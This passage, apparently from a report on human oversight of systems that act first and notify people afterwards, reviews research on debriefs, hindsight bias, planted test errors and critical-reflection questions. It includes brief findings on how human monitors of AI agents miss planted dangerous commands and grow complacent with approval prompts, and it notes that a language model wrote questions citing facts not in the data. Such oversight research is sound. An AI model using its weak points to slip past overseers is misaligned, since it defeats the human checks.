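Keeping the outcome from reviewers can be difficult. Everybody in the building may have heard about the visitor, and the guard on duty certainly has. Later entries in the log can reveal the outcome. Reviewers who know they see only failures can also guess it, so whoever selects the cases has to include some that ended well.

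Reviewers should see the result eventually, because it is evidence about how reliable the system is. They only need to record their opinion of the decision first.

### What debriefs achieve

The *debrief*, or after-action review, is the closest thing to post-decision analysis that researchers have tested widely. After an exercise or a piece of work, people discuss what happened and plan what to do differently. The US Army has used debriefs for decades. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples covering 2,136 individuals or teams. The debriefs, which lasted 18 minutes on average, improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three samples that had extremely large effects.

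The effect size was 0.58 for objective measures, such as simulator scores, and 1.07 when someone rated the performance. Many of the studies did not assign people at random, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Simulations supplied 40 of the 46 samples. The effect in the six real settings was a little smaller, at 0.56.

*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020), a later analysis of 61 studies, found a larger effect, 0.79, across several measures of how well training had worked. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the quality of this analysis as fairly low because the analysis did not examine how much results varied between studies and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results.

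The two analyses differ on who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews led by the participants worked best in some combinations, for example when the participants had an objective record of their performance.

These results are encouraging for people who want to get better at their own jobs, but the overseer of an act-first system has to judge something that a machine did. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a discussion as a debrief only if people take an active part, not if they passively receive feedback, so a guard who reads a notice in the morning has not had a debrief. Both analyses also measured how well training worked or how well people performed, whereas post-decision analysis is supposed to correct people's view of how predictable a result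 was.

Performance can improve while hindsight bias remains. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) gives the example of two students who treat a simulated patient for dizziness and nausea. The patient's blood pressure drops, recovers briefly and then collapses. One student leaves to get help only after the patient's heart stops. In the debrief, everybody agrees that the students should have called for help much earlier.

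The lesson that the two students should have called for help sooner seems obvious in the review because everybody now knows about the cardiac arrest. At the time, the students did not know what was wrong, and sending one of them for help would have left only one to treat the patient. In later simulations, students may call for help at the first sign of trouble, and an assessor may record this as an improvement. But they may have learned only that simulated patients tend to get worse, which is less true of real patients.

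Motavalli and Nestel searched for research on hindsight bias in patient simulations and found no article devoted to it. They suggest pausing a simulation for discussion before the outcome is known, or sometimes ending it before the patient deteriorates. They also warn that replaying a video could strengthen the bias by making events seem to lead smoothly to their result. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that reviews improved performance about as much with recordings and similar aids (an effect size of 0.66) as without them (0.62), while Keiser and Arthur found that objective records helped. These findings don't settle whether video strengthens hindsight bias, because a recording could improve people's performance and still make the ending look inevitable.

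The person leading the review may be biased too. In *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024) point out that instructors run the same scenario repeatedly, so they may forget how confusing it was the first time and judge learners too harshly. They base this on their experience and present no data. An investigator who has seen the same software fault at five companies could likewise be too harsh on an overseer who is seeing it for the first time.

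Little of this research concerns decisions made by machines. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser examined 91 studies and found that technology was common but mostly supported people's work. In 92% of the reviews, it helped people carry out the task they later discussed.

Woods and colleagues do discuss automation, and they describe a discouraging study of every incident in one medical service over six months. When awkward computer systems had played a part, the institution's own reviewers rarely considered how people interacted with them. They concentrated on the staff involved and on how staff should work around the computer's faults. Reviewers of an act-first system could make the same mistake by asking why the guard was slow to read the notice but not why the timer locked the door.

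### Why reviewers should look at successes

Plaum and colleagues recommend evaluating cases regardless of their result. In their chest pain case, nearly a quarter of the doctors who read of a good result considered poor care adequate. A hospital that investigates only bad results would never have reviewed that case.

Looking at successes also helps reviewers resist hindsight bias, because it shows how often a warning sign appears when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the timer locks the door on 1,000 nights and traps somebody on ten. On eight of those ten, the badge records show that someone had not signed out. A reviewer who looks only at the ten failures sees what seems to be a warning that anyone should have noticed.

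Now suppose that people often forget to sign out, so that the same sign appears on 40% of the nights when nobody gets trapped:

| Badge records | Somebody trapped | Nobody trapped | Chance that somebody is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person has not signed out | 8 | 396 | 2.0% |
| Everybody has signed out | 2 | 594 | 0.3% |

The sign is useful, since the risk is about six times as high when it appears. But on 98% of the nights when it appears, nobody is trapped, so a guard who ignored it was not overlooking something obvious. The reviewers can find this out without examining all 990 uneventful nights, because a random sample of 50 would contain about 20 with a missing sign-out.

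The sample also leads to a better rule. Reviewers who saw only the failures might stop the timer from locking the door whenever somebody has not signed out, which would leave the building open on 404 nights. Once they know how common missing sign-outs are, they might instead ask the guard to check the lobby on those nights. That could prevent up to eight of the ten incidents and still let the door lock every night.

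### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Random samples show how often the system goes wrong only if the people checking them notice its mistakes. One way to test whether they do is to plant mistakes. Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button on seeing something suspicious. The software immediately shows whether the item was a test, and if it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without the added item.

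The test images measure how well screeners search, and they also make threats less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats in X-Ray Baggage* describes experiments in which people were less likely to find a target when it appeared in about 2% of images than when it appeared in 50%. People become less willing to report a target if they hardly ever see one. An overseer whose system rarely fails may similarly become less willing to report a failure.

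Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found an average of 88% of the planted items. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that experimenters had planted among permission prompts. The difference may have many causes. Screeners are trained, know that test images are coming, get feedback on each one and may have to retrain if they miss too many. Looking for threats is also their only task at that moment, whereas the testers were trying to get programming done.

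Even trained airport screeners become less attentive as they work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study using test images in which the detection rate of screeners with a high workload began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. The European Union limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, but the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during those 20 minutes.

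It takes many planted errors to assess one person. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners had seen over four years. They found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. This means that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores came from real differences between them, and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues regard 0.7 as enough for a rough first impression, but recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long:

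new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Starting from *r* = 0.7, a reliability of 0.8 requires *k* ≈ 1.7, or about 170 images.

At the airport in this study, software added a threat to 2.9% of the images. If an overseer received 20 notices a day and the same share were tests, collecting 100 results would take nearly six months. Planted errors therefore work better for measuring a whole team than for grading a guard who sees a few notices a night.

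The screeners' scores predicted how well they found real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through the checkpoint, which matters because planted errors can look artificial. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 test images, and 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Someone who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so a person who reported every bag would get a perfect score.

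A system that acts first and informs people afterwards could test its overseer by sending a notice about a faulty action it never took. It would have to reveal the test as soon as the overseer responded, so that nobody tried, for example, to reverse a payment that was never made.

The results could also help estimate how many real faults remain undiscovered. If overseers catch 60 of 100 planted faults and find 12 real ones, there were probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real faults, of which they missed eight. This assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If overseers catch only 40% of the real faults, there were about 30, and they missed 18.

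## Do critical questioning prompts restore scrutiny?

Van Rooy's other remedy is to ask the overseer critical questions. A review takes a meeting and some preparation, but a system can include a question in every notice. Researchers have mostly studied such questions as a remedy for one problem at a time, either to make a known result look less certain or to stop people from accepting a machine's answer too easily.

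### Thinking of other outcomes

A guard who knows how the night ended might recover some of the earlier uncertainty by explaining how it could have ended differently. Slovic and Fischhoff tested this idea in three experiments in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). People who learned what a study had found tended to believe that they had known it all along, but the effect shrank when the researchers made them consider how the study could have turned out otherwise. FORRT lists one replication, which supported the existence of the bias, but does not list it as a test of whether considering other outcomes reduces the bias.

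Arkes and others found something similar among clinicians in a 1988 study that Roese and Vohs describe. The clinicians read a patient's symptoms, considered competing diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and learned which one was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. Those who did showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some.

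Roese and Vohs attribute the benefit to how people search for causes. Once people know a result, the facts that fit it come to mind first, and people tend to stop at the first explanation that works. Looking for reasons why other results could have happened brings up facts they would have passed over. An auditor, for example, could ask which other decisions might have produced the same accounts and which might have produced very different ones.

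The alternative people consider may not have to be the opposite of what happened. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that any plausible alternative helps, because thinking of one leads people to think of others. However, their participants explained hypothetical outcomes rather than looking back on real ones.

### Why asking for ten alternatives backfired

If one alternative helps, ten might seem better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this with Fischhoff's passage on the Gurkha war. They told students that one side had won, asked for either two or ten ways in which the other side could have won, and then asked for a probability. The second of their two experiments, with 79 students, is the more informative because one group learned the outcome but listed no alternatives:

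| Group | Students | Mean estimate for the winning side | Hindsight bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 19 | 48.3% | |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | 20 | 58.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned who won, asked for two alternatives | 19 | 54.3% | 6.0 |
| Learned who won, asked for ten alternatives | 21 | 68.0% | 19.7 |

(Students in the first group estimated the chances of one side or the other.)

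Asking for ten alternatives doubled the hindsight bias. The first experiment, with 56 students, showed the same pattern. Those who had listed two ways the losing side could have won gave it a 44.7% chance, while those who had tried to list ten gave it only 24.1%.

Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty of listing alternatives as a sign that the war could have ended in few other ways. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the median rating was 6 for listing ten alternatives and 3 for listing two. In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing twelve made the bias worse, unless people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

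Difficulty thinking of alternatives can be real evidence that few exist. Locking a door can lead to only a few results, so a guard who runs out of ideas after three may have listed most of them. But the students who tried to list ten alternatives averaged about seven in the first experiment and nine in the second. They doubted the outcome less than the students who stopped at two, even though they had come up with more reasons to doubt it.

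The evidence that two alternatives help is much weaker. Students who listed two did not differ significantly from those who listed none or from those who did not know the outcome, so the result does not show whether listing two reduces the bias. The bias fell by 3.9 points, but with about 20 students in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 5.

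There is also reason for caution about the backfire itself. Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reports that Lawrence Sanna left the university several months after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, presented evidence of "odd statistical patterns" in Sanna's work. Stanford University's *Lawrence Sanna*, a list of press coverage, includes a January 2013 headline about an eighth retraction. None of this shows that a particular finding is false, but researchers with no connection to Sanna should repeat the backfire experiments, and his experiments on whether people mistake ease of explanation for foresight, before anyone relies on them.

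Roese and Vohs advise asking for no more than two or three alternatives. An overseer with a queue of notices has no time to think of ten, so the advice is sensible even if the backfire turns out to be unreliable.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Thinking of other outcomes does not help much if the overseer has never looked at the evidence. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested *cognitive forcing functions*, steps in an interface that interrupt quick acceptance of a machine's advice. The software may make people decide for themselves before they see the advice, or show an explanation only after a delay or on request. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the steps they tested reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

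Later work has tried giving people something to think about rather than just a delay. One approach shows the evidence for and against each option but recommends none. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, cite a 2024 study in which this reduced over-reliance. But in a 2023 study that Fischer and colleagues describe, it did little to improve the accuracy of physicians' diagnoses, although the physicians became more confident in them. An overseer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate could be harder to correct.

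Another approach is to phrase the machine's explanation as a question. The software shows "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" instead of stating that the patient has the flu because of a headache. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and others, people were better at spotting faulty logic when they got the question. It would be easy to reword a notice in the same way, so that "Door locked because there was no movement" becomes "If there was no movement for 20 minutes, does it follow that the building was empty?"

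It is harder to make people decide first when the system acts first, but a two-part notice could withhold both the result and the system's reason until the overseer has given an opinion. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) offer a theoretical argument for this order. They propose that an explanation does harm if it comes before people can reflect, and that people who have a plausible explanation rarely look for a more accurate one. They derive both claims from a theory of how people make sense of events in organisations.

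### Questions about a person's own reasoning

Haselager and others (2023) suggested going further with a *reflection machine*, software that questions the decision-maker, but left open what it should ask. Fischer and colleagues, including Haselager, try to answer that with their taxonomy. It builds on Socratic questioning, a teaching method that uses a series of questions to bring out the assumptions and gaps in someone's thinking.

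Five common kinds of Socratic question could apply to the east door like this:

| What the question probes | Typical form | At the east door |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "What do you mean by...?" | What counts as an empty building? |
| Assumptions | "Why do you assume...?" | Why assume that people inside would be moving? |
| Reasons | "How do you know that...?" | How do you know that the sensor covers the side rooms? |
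| Implications | "If..., what is likely to happen?" | If somebody is inside, how will they get out? |
| Alternatives | "What else should we consider?" | Could the timer have waited for the last person to sign out? |

Fischer and colleagues adapted such questions to decisions people make with a machine's help, mainly in medicine. They identified ten elements a question can address. The question "Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were 5 years older?" draws attention to the point where the machine's recommendation would change. Another, "How does the machine recommendation compare to your assumptions?", addresses the person's own thinking.

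The taxonomy offers designers questions they could ask, but doesn't show which ones work. Fischer and colleagues discussed it briefly with two medical and three educational researchers and left an experiment to future work. The preprint had described an evaluation in education that "confirms the applicability and expected benefits", which is a strong conclusion to draw from such conversations.

The right question also depends on why the overseer went wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence from people who know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. A guard who never opens the camera image needs a question that prompts him to look at it. If he has seen somebody in the image and still believes the system's message that the building is empty, he should be asked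 why he trusts the system more than the image.

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines for both hindsight bias and complacency, but they make a philosophical argument and report no experiment of their own. To illustrate the stakes, they cite a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

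### A test with house prices

Tian and colleagues built a system that questions people's own reasoning and compared it with ordinary AI advice. Participants had to predict whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. The questioning worked as follows:

1. The participant chose a price category, selected the features that supported the choice, such as living area or kitchen quality, and rated their confidence.
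2. An AI model calculated how likely that category was if it knew only the selected features. It then repeated the calculation with one feature added or removed.
3. If the change was large enough to suggest a gap or a weak point in the argument, the system asked about that feature, for example how adding it would affect the participant's confidence.
4. Once the participant had answered, the system showed the model's estimate of the change and the pattern in past sales. The participant could then revise the prediction.

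The system also asked about the strongest case for a different price category. For a feature that the participant had left out, the calculation was

change = P(category | selected features and the new one) − P(category | selected features)

where P is the model's probability. Suppose someone predicts a high price because of the living area and the kitchen, and the model puts the chance of a high price at 60% on those two features. If adding the age of the house lowers this to 50%, the change is −10 points. The threshold was 4 points, so the system would ask about the age.

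The experiment had 402 participants in four groups. One group got no help, one got the model's recommendation with an explanation, one saw the evidence for and against each category, and one got the questions. Each person in the three groups with help used it for ten houses, and the model was right about eight of them. The questions and the plain recommendation compared like this:

| | Recommendation | Questions |
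|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who got questions accepted fewer of the model's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Over ten houses, they accepted about 0.25 fewer wrong answers (2 × 0.127) and rejected about 0.63 more correct ones (8 × 0.079). So the questions were worth asking only if accepting a wrong answer was at least two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The group with questions was not significantly more or less accurate than any other group, including the one that had no help.

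It is also doubtful that the questions caused the drop in over-reliance. Participants who were asked them never saw the model's prediction, and that alone may explain why their answers matched its mistakes less often. An after-the-fact notice can't hide the system's decision, because its purpose is to report that decision.

Of the 102 participants who gave a valid answer, 75 would have preferred a direct recommendation and 22 preferred the questions. Some complained of too much information, and one wrote that the system "made me doubt my answers more". Those who liked the questions said the system made them think for themselves first.

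The drop in over-reliance appeared only among people who knew something about the property market, were very familiar with AI or had a university degree. These subgroups were small. For example, only 93 people described themselves as very familiar with AI, and they were spread over four groups. If the pattern is real, detailed questions may help inexperienced overseers least.

### What clinicians made of the questions

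In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) turned their taxonomy into a working prototype. They copied a system that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain and added five questions next to its predictions. One was when and where on the spine an earlier operation had taken place. Another was whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%.

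In later interviews, six spine specialists generally thought that the questions would not help them much to reflect on their decisions. They considered some of the factors anyway, such as previous operations, and thought that others, such as age, mattered less. An operation from 20 years ago may also hardly matter, even if it has a large effect on the system's prediction. But the specialists could imagine the questions serving as reminders at the end of a long day, or helping new clinicians understand the system.

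The researchers concluded from the six interviews that a good question fits the context, concerns something outside the person's standard reasoning, and has an answer that the person can find and act on. It also has to come at the right time and not demand too much. The interviews can't show whether questions that meet these criteria improve decisions.

The group has also used a language model to write the questions. A few of the questions mentioned facts that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. An overseer who got such a question would waste time looking for a record that does not exist. If an AI agent also wrote the questions about its own work, they would be unlikely to cover mistakes it had overlooked.

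### Before the decision or after the action?

People in the hindsight studies got the questions after the result, but they had no machine's action to check. In the studies of machine advice, the questions came before the person's final decision, when nobody knew the result.

| Subject of the study | When the question comes | Has a machine acted? | Does the person know the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
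| Scientific findings, diagnoses, the Gurkha war | After the result | No | Yes |
| Steps that force people to think | Before the final decision | No | No |
| House prices | After a first decision, before the final one | No | No |
| Back pain | Next to the prediction, before the choice of treatment | No | No |
| *Early notice* | After the action | Yes | No |
| *Late notice* | After the action | Yes | Yes |

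None of the studies covers the last two rows, which describe the overseer of an act-first system. The conditions in research on machine advice more closely resemble an early notice, when the result is still open and the overseer may be able to reverse the action. Hindsight research is closer to the case of a late notice, although an overseer, unlike a student reading about Nepal, has a job to do and may be blamed.

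Fischer and colleagues deliberately focus on reflection during a decision. A clinician who finds a good answer to a question at that point can still choose another treatment, but a guard who finds one the next morning can only change the timer's settings or watch more closely the following night. If he lacks the authority to do either, the question fails Fischer and colleagues' requirement that people can act on the answer.

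The house-price system also needed the participant's own prediction and reasons as material for its questions. Overseers who hear of an action only afterwards have neither, so a notice would first have to prompt them for both.

### One notice, three questions

Suppose that the guard gets this notice at 07:00: "East door locked at 22:00. Reason: closing time, no movement for 20 minutes. Result: nobody needed the door before 06:00." Everything went well, so he has little reason to think about it. Three questions could make him do so:

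| Question | Effect it targets | A useful answer | An answer by rote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What else could have happened? | Hindsight bias | "Someone working quietly in a side room could have been locked in." | "Someone could have been inside." |
| What evidence would show that the action was wrong? | Complacency and automation bias | "A person on the side-room camera at 22:00." | "A complaint." |
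| Would you judge it the same if the result had been bad? | Outcome bias | "No, I would have asked why it ignored the badge records." | "Yes." |

#### What else could have happened?

One or two answers are enough. The guard should explain how a different result could have happened, not why this one did. If he writes "someone would have been trapped if I hadn't done my rounds", he has also explained why nobody was, which can strengthen the bias. The instruction could be "Describe a night when the same decision would have gone wrong."

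#### What evidence would show that the action was wrong?

This question only helps if the guard then looks at the evidence, and some evidence is much more useful than other evidence. A good check gives a different result when the action was wrong than when it was right. Suppose that somebody is still inside on 1% of nights. If a missing sign-out appears on 80% of those nights and on 40% of the others, finding one raises the chance that somebody was inside from 1% to only 2%:

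(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 2%

Now suppose that the camera software reports a person on 90% of the nights when somebody is inside and on 1% of the others. A report then raises the chance to about 48%:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

The guard should therefore look at the camera first. The programmers who tested a coding agent made extra checks, but many were too generic to meet this standard.

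The question would work best at the top of the notice, before the reason and the result. Once the guard has read that nobody needed the door, he may feel that the matter is settled, even though a person could have been inside and left by another exit.

#### Would you judge it the same if the result had been bad?

The guard can say yes and wrongly believe it, as some of Baron and Hershey's students did. A better question assumes a bad result and asks for criticism: "A visitor spent the night in the lobby. What should the system have done differently?" If the guard answers that it should have checked the badge records, he can see that it didn't check them last night either, and that the good outcome didn't make the decision any better.

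If the visitor really had been trapped, the question would instead be what the guard would have thought of the decision on a quiet night. Both questions are about the decision, not the system's reliability, which the guard can reasonably doubt more after a bad result. Hiding the result from him at first would protect him better than asking him to imagine a different one, but that is impossible once he knows it.

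### Time, habit and rote answers

Answering three questions properly might take a minute per notice. That is manageable for a guard who gets five notices a night, but someone overseeing an AI agent that takes 500 actions a day would need more than eight hours.

A rough calculation shows when the minute is worth spending. Suppose that 1% of actions are faulty, a fault does $1,000 of harm, and the overseer can undo 80% of it after noticing. If questions help the overseer catch an extra 12.7% of faults, as the house-price figures might suggest, the average benefit per notice is

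0.01 × 0.127 × 0.8 × $1,000 ≈ $1.02

But questions may also lead people to reverse actions that were fine. If the overseer needlessly reverses an extra 7.9% of the sound actions, at a cost of $10 each, the average loss is

0.99 × 0.079 × $10 ≈ $0.78

This leaves a benefit of about 23 cents for a minute of work, which is hardly worth it. If a fault does $10,000 of harm, the benefit rises to more than $9. These figures are generous because they assume the questions caused the improvement, which is in doubt. Even so, the calculation suggests reserving questions for actions that could do serious damage and can still be undone by the overseer, plus a small random sample of the rest.

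The theory behind the house-price system includes a *quick test*, in which people weigh the stakes, uncertainty and time available before they start to examine their own reasoning. Tian and colleagues left the test out because they wanted to try every part of the system, so participants had to work through every type of problem it found. A more selective version might be less tiring.

Questions could lose their effect with repetition, as requests for approval seemed to do with Anthropic's testers. The house-price experiment included only ten houses, too few to show whether questions do. Answering a question takes more effort than clicking, which may keep people alert for longer, or may just give them a stronger reason to find a stock answer, such as "Someone could have been inside", that fits every notice from the door.

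Asking for a fact that changes from night to night, such as when the last person signed out, can make rote answers harder. It would also expose people who open a record without taking it in, as some students in the simulated space capsule did. But a guard can copy a time from a log without thinking about what it means, so questions about alternatives and criticism are still necessary to show that he thought about it.

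It is also hard to tell from the answers whether the questions work. Fischer and colleagues propose a questionnaire on how far a system made people think, with items such as whether it helped them compare different options. They have not yet validated it, and people who feel they have thought carefully may still miss faults. A more direct test would be to plant false notices and see whether overseers who answer the questions catch more of them than overseers who don't. If they catch no more, answering the questions has become a formality, even if the answers sound sensible.
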